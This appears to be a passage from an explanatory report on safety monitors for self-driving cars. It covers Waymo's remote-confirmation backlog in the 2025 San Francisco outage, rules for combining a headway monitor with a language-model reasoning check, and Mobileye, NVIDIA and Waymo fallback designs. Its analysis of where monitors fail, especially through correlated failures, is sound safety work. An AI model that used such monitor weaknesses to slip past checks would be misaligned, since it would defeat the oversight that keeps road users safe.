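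Asking a human can take too long when many cars ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm the decision. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came so close together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

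A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive, few cars wait long. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. Each waiting car may also block a junction, so that other cars need help too. According to an article from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking each other, so the order in which operators freed them mattered. A system that handles each car separately may not find the right order.

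Each of those requests may have been sensible for the car that made it. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Afterwards it gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which in effect lowers the alarm rate there. Philip Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Such proof would need to include how many requests the cars made and how long they waited, which Waymo has not disclosed.

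### Should either monitor be able to stop the car, or only both together?

A car with a proximity monitor and an intent monitor needs a rule for combining them. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the headway monitor flagged four of the nine unsafe plans, and the lane-aware reasoning check, with Opus as the judge, flagged seven.

If the two monitors' alarms are statistically independent, among the unsafe plans and among the safe ones, the chance that at least one flags an unsafe plan is

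$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{4}{9}\right)\left(1 - \frac{7}{9}\right) = \frac{71}{81} \approx 0.88$$

and the chance that both do is 4/9 × 7/9, or about 0.35. The same calculation works for false alarms.

| Alarm rule | Recall | Safe plans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headway monitor alone (measured) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 11% |
| Reasoning check alone (measured) | 0.78 | 0.20 | 28% |
| Either one (calculated) | 0.88 | 0.49 | 15% |
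| Both together (calculated) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 32% |

Nobody measured the values in the last two rows, and the assumption used to calculate them may be wrong. Without that assumption, the published counts show only that the "either" rule would have a recall between 0.78 and 1 and flag 36% to 56% of safe plans. The "both" rule would have a recall between 0.22 and 0.44 and flag 0% to 20% of safe plans. Busy scenes might set off both monitors at once, which would make "either" less useful. If the headway monitor mainly catches close traffic and the reasoning check mainly catches plans that leave the road, "either" would do better than the table suggests.

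Neither rule would be fit to control the brakes. Under the "either" rule, where one alarm is enough, the car would brake for about half of all safe plans. Under the "both" rule, it would miss about two-thirds of unsafe plans and, at ten plans a second, still brake falsely roughly every 1.4 seconds if the false alarms were evenly spread. The car could instead slow slightly on one alarm and brake on two, but a confident collision alarm should be able to brake the car by itself. Otherwise, the car would only slow slightly when the proximity monitor alone detected a real collision course.

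The problem also arises with several sensors. At the CES trade show in 2025, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, discussed a car that brakes whenever its camera, radar or lidar signals it to. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) reports that this triples unnecessary braking.

### How Mobileye, NVIDIA and Waymo choose between plans

Three systems can settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, by majority vote, but they can less easily settle where a lane lies, because all three may give different answers. Mobileye therefore gives them separate roles. A primary system gives an answer, a guardian checks whether it is valid, and a fallback system provides another if the guardian rejects the first.

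The result is wrong only if at least two of the primary, guardian and fallback fail. For instance, the guardian may accept a wrong answer from the primary, or reject the primary's answer when the fallback's is wrong. If each fails independently with probability ε, the chance of a wrong result is at most about 3ε², or three in a million for a failure rate of one in 1,000. A false alarm from the guardian does no harm as long as the fallback is right.

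The weak point is again the assumption that failures are independent. If a tenth of the failures came from a shared cause, such as glare that misleads both the primary and the guardian, the combined system would fail at least once in 10,000 cases, over 30 times as often as with independent failures. Mobileye states this assumption in its theorem, but the slide gives no measured failure rates or evidence that it holds. Mobileye also keeps some rules out of the learned parts. According to its *Compound AI*, RSS encodes safety principles that the system doesn't need to learn.

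NVIDIA runs a conventional modular stack, with separate perception, prediction and planning, in parallel with an end-to-end learned model. A diagram in its product brief (NVIDIA, 2025) shows either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan" going to the car's controls. This design is already on sale. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes it as the basis of driver assistance in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

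In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a "policy and safety evaluator" that switches back to a simpler system when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026). This resembles Simplex, but a switch based on confidence works only if the learned system has low confidence when it is wrong. In the Fail2Drive comparison, the uncertainty monitor missed a pedestrian because the planner's scores didn't indicate uncertainty for long enough.

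According to NVIDIA, its rule-based layer also includes functions that don't depend on confidence, such as automatic emergency braking, collision warning and lane departure warning. The first two are proximity monitors, and the third compares the car's position with its lane but not its route. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers only to "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo. These documents don't specify the evaluator's thresholds, how often the fallback plan drives the car, or whether the two stacks share sensors and detections, which could make them fail together.

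Waymo checks its learned planner's output with a separate layer in the car. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo does this because even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as what Waymo calls a "hard backstop".

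The layer is based on AI, so it differs from the simple, provable checker that Sha described. It may also depend partly on the system it checks. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the network that generates the car's trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation", and the validation uses objects and road features that the same model has identified. If the model fails to identify an object, both the trajectory generation and the validation could miss it.

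Neither post explains whether the backstop makes the car brake, pull over or take another trajectory, or how often it intervenes. Neither mentions a comparison with the route. Waymo had described the layer by December 2025, but its cars still drove into floodwater and closed freeway lanes the following spring. The August 2026 post adds that the layer checks compliance with traffic law, but doesn't explain why it didn't prevent this.
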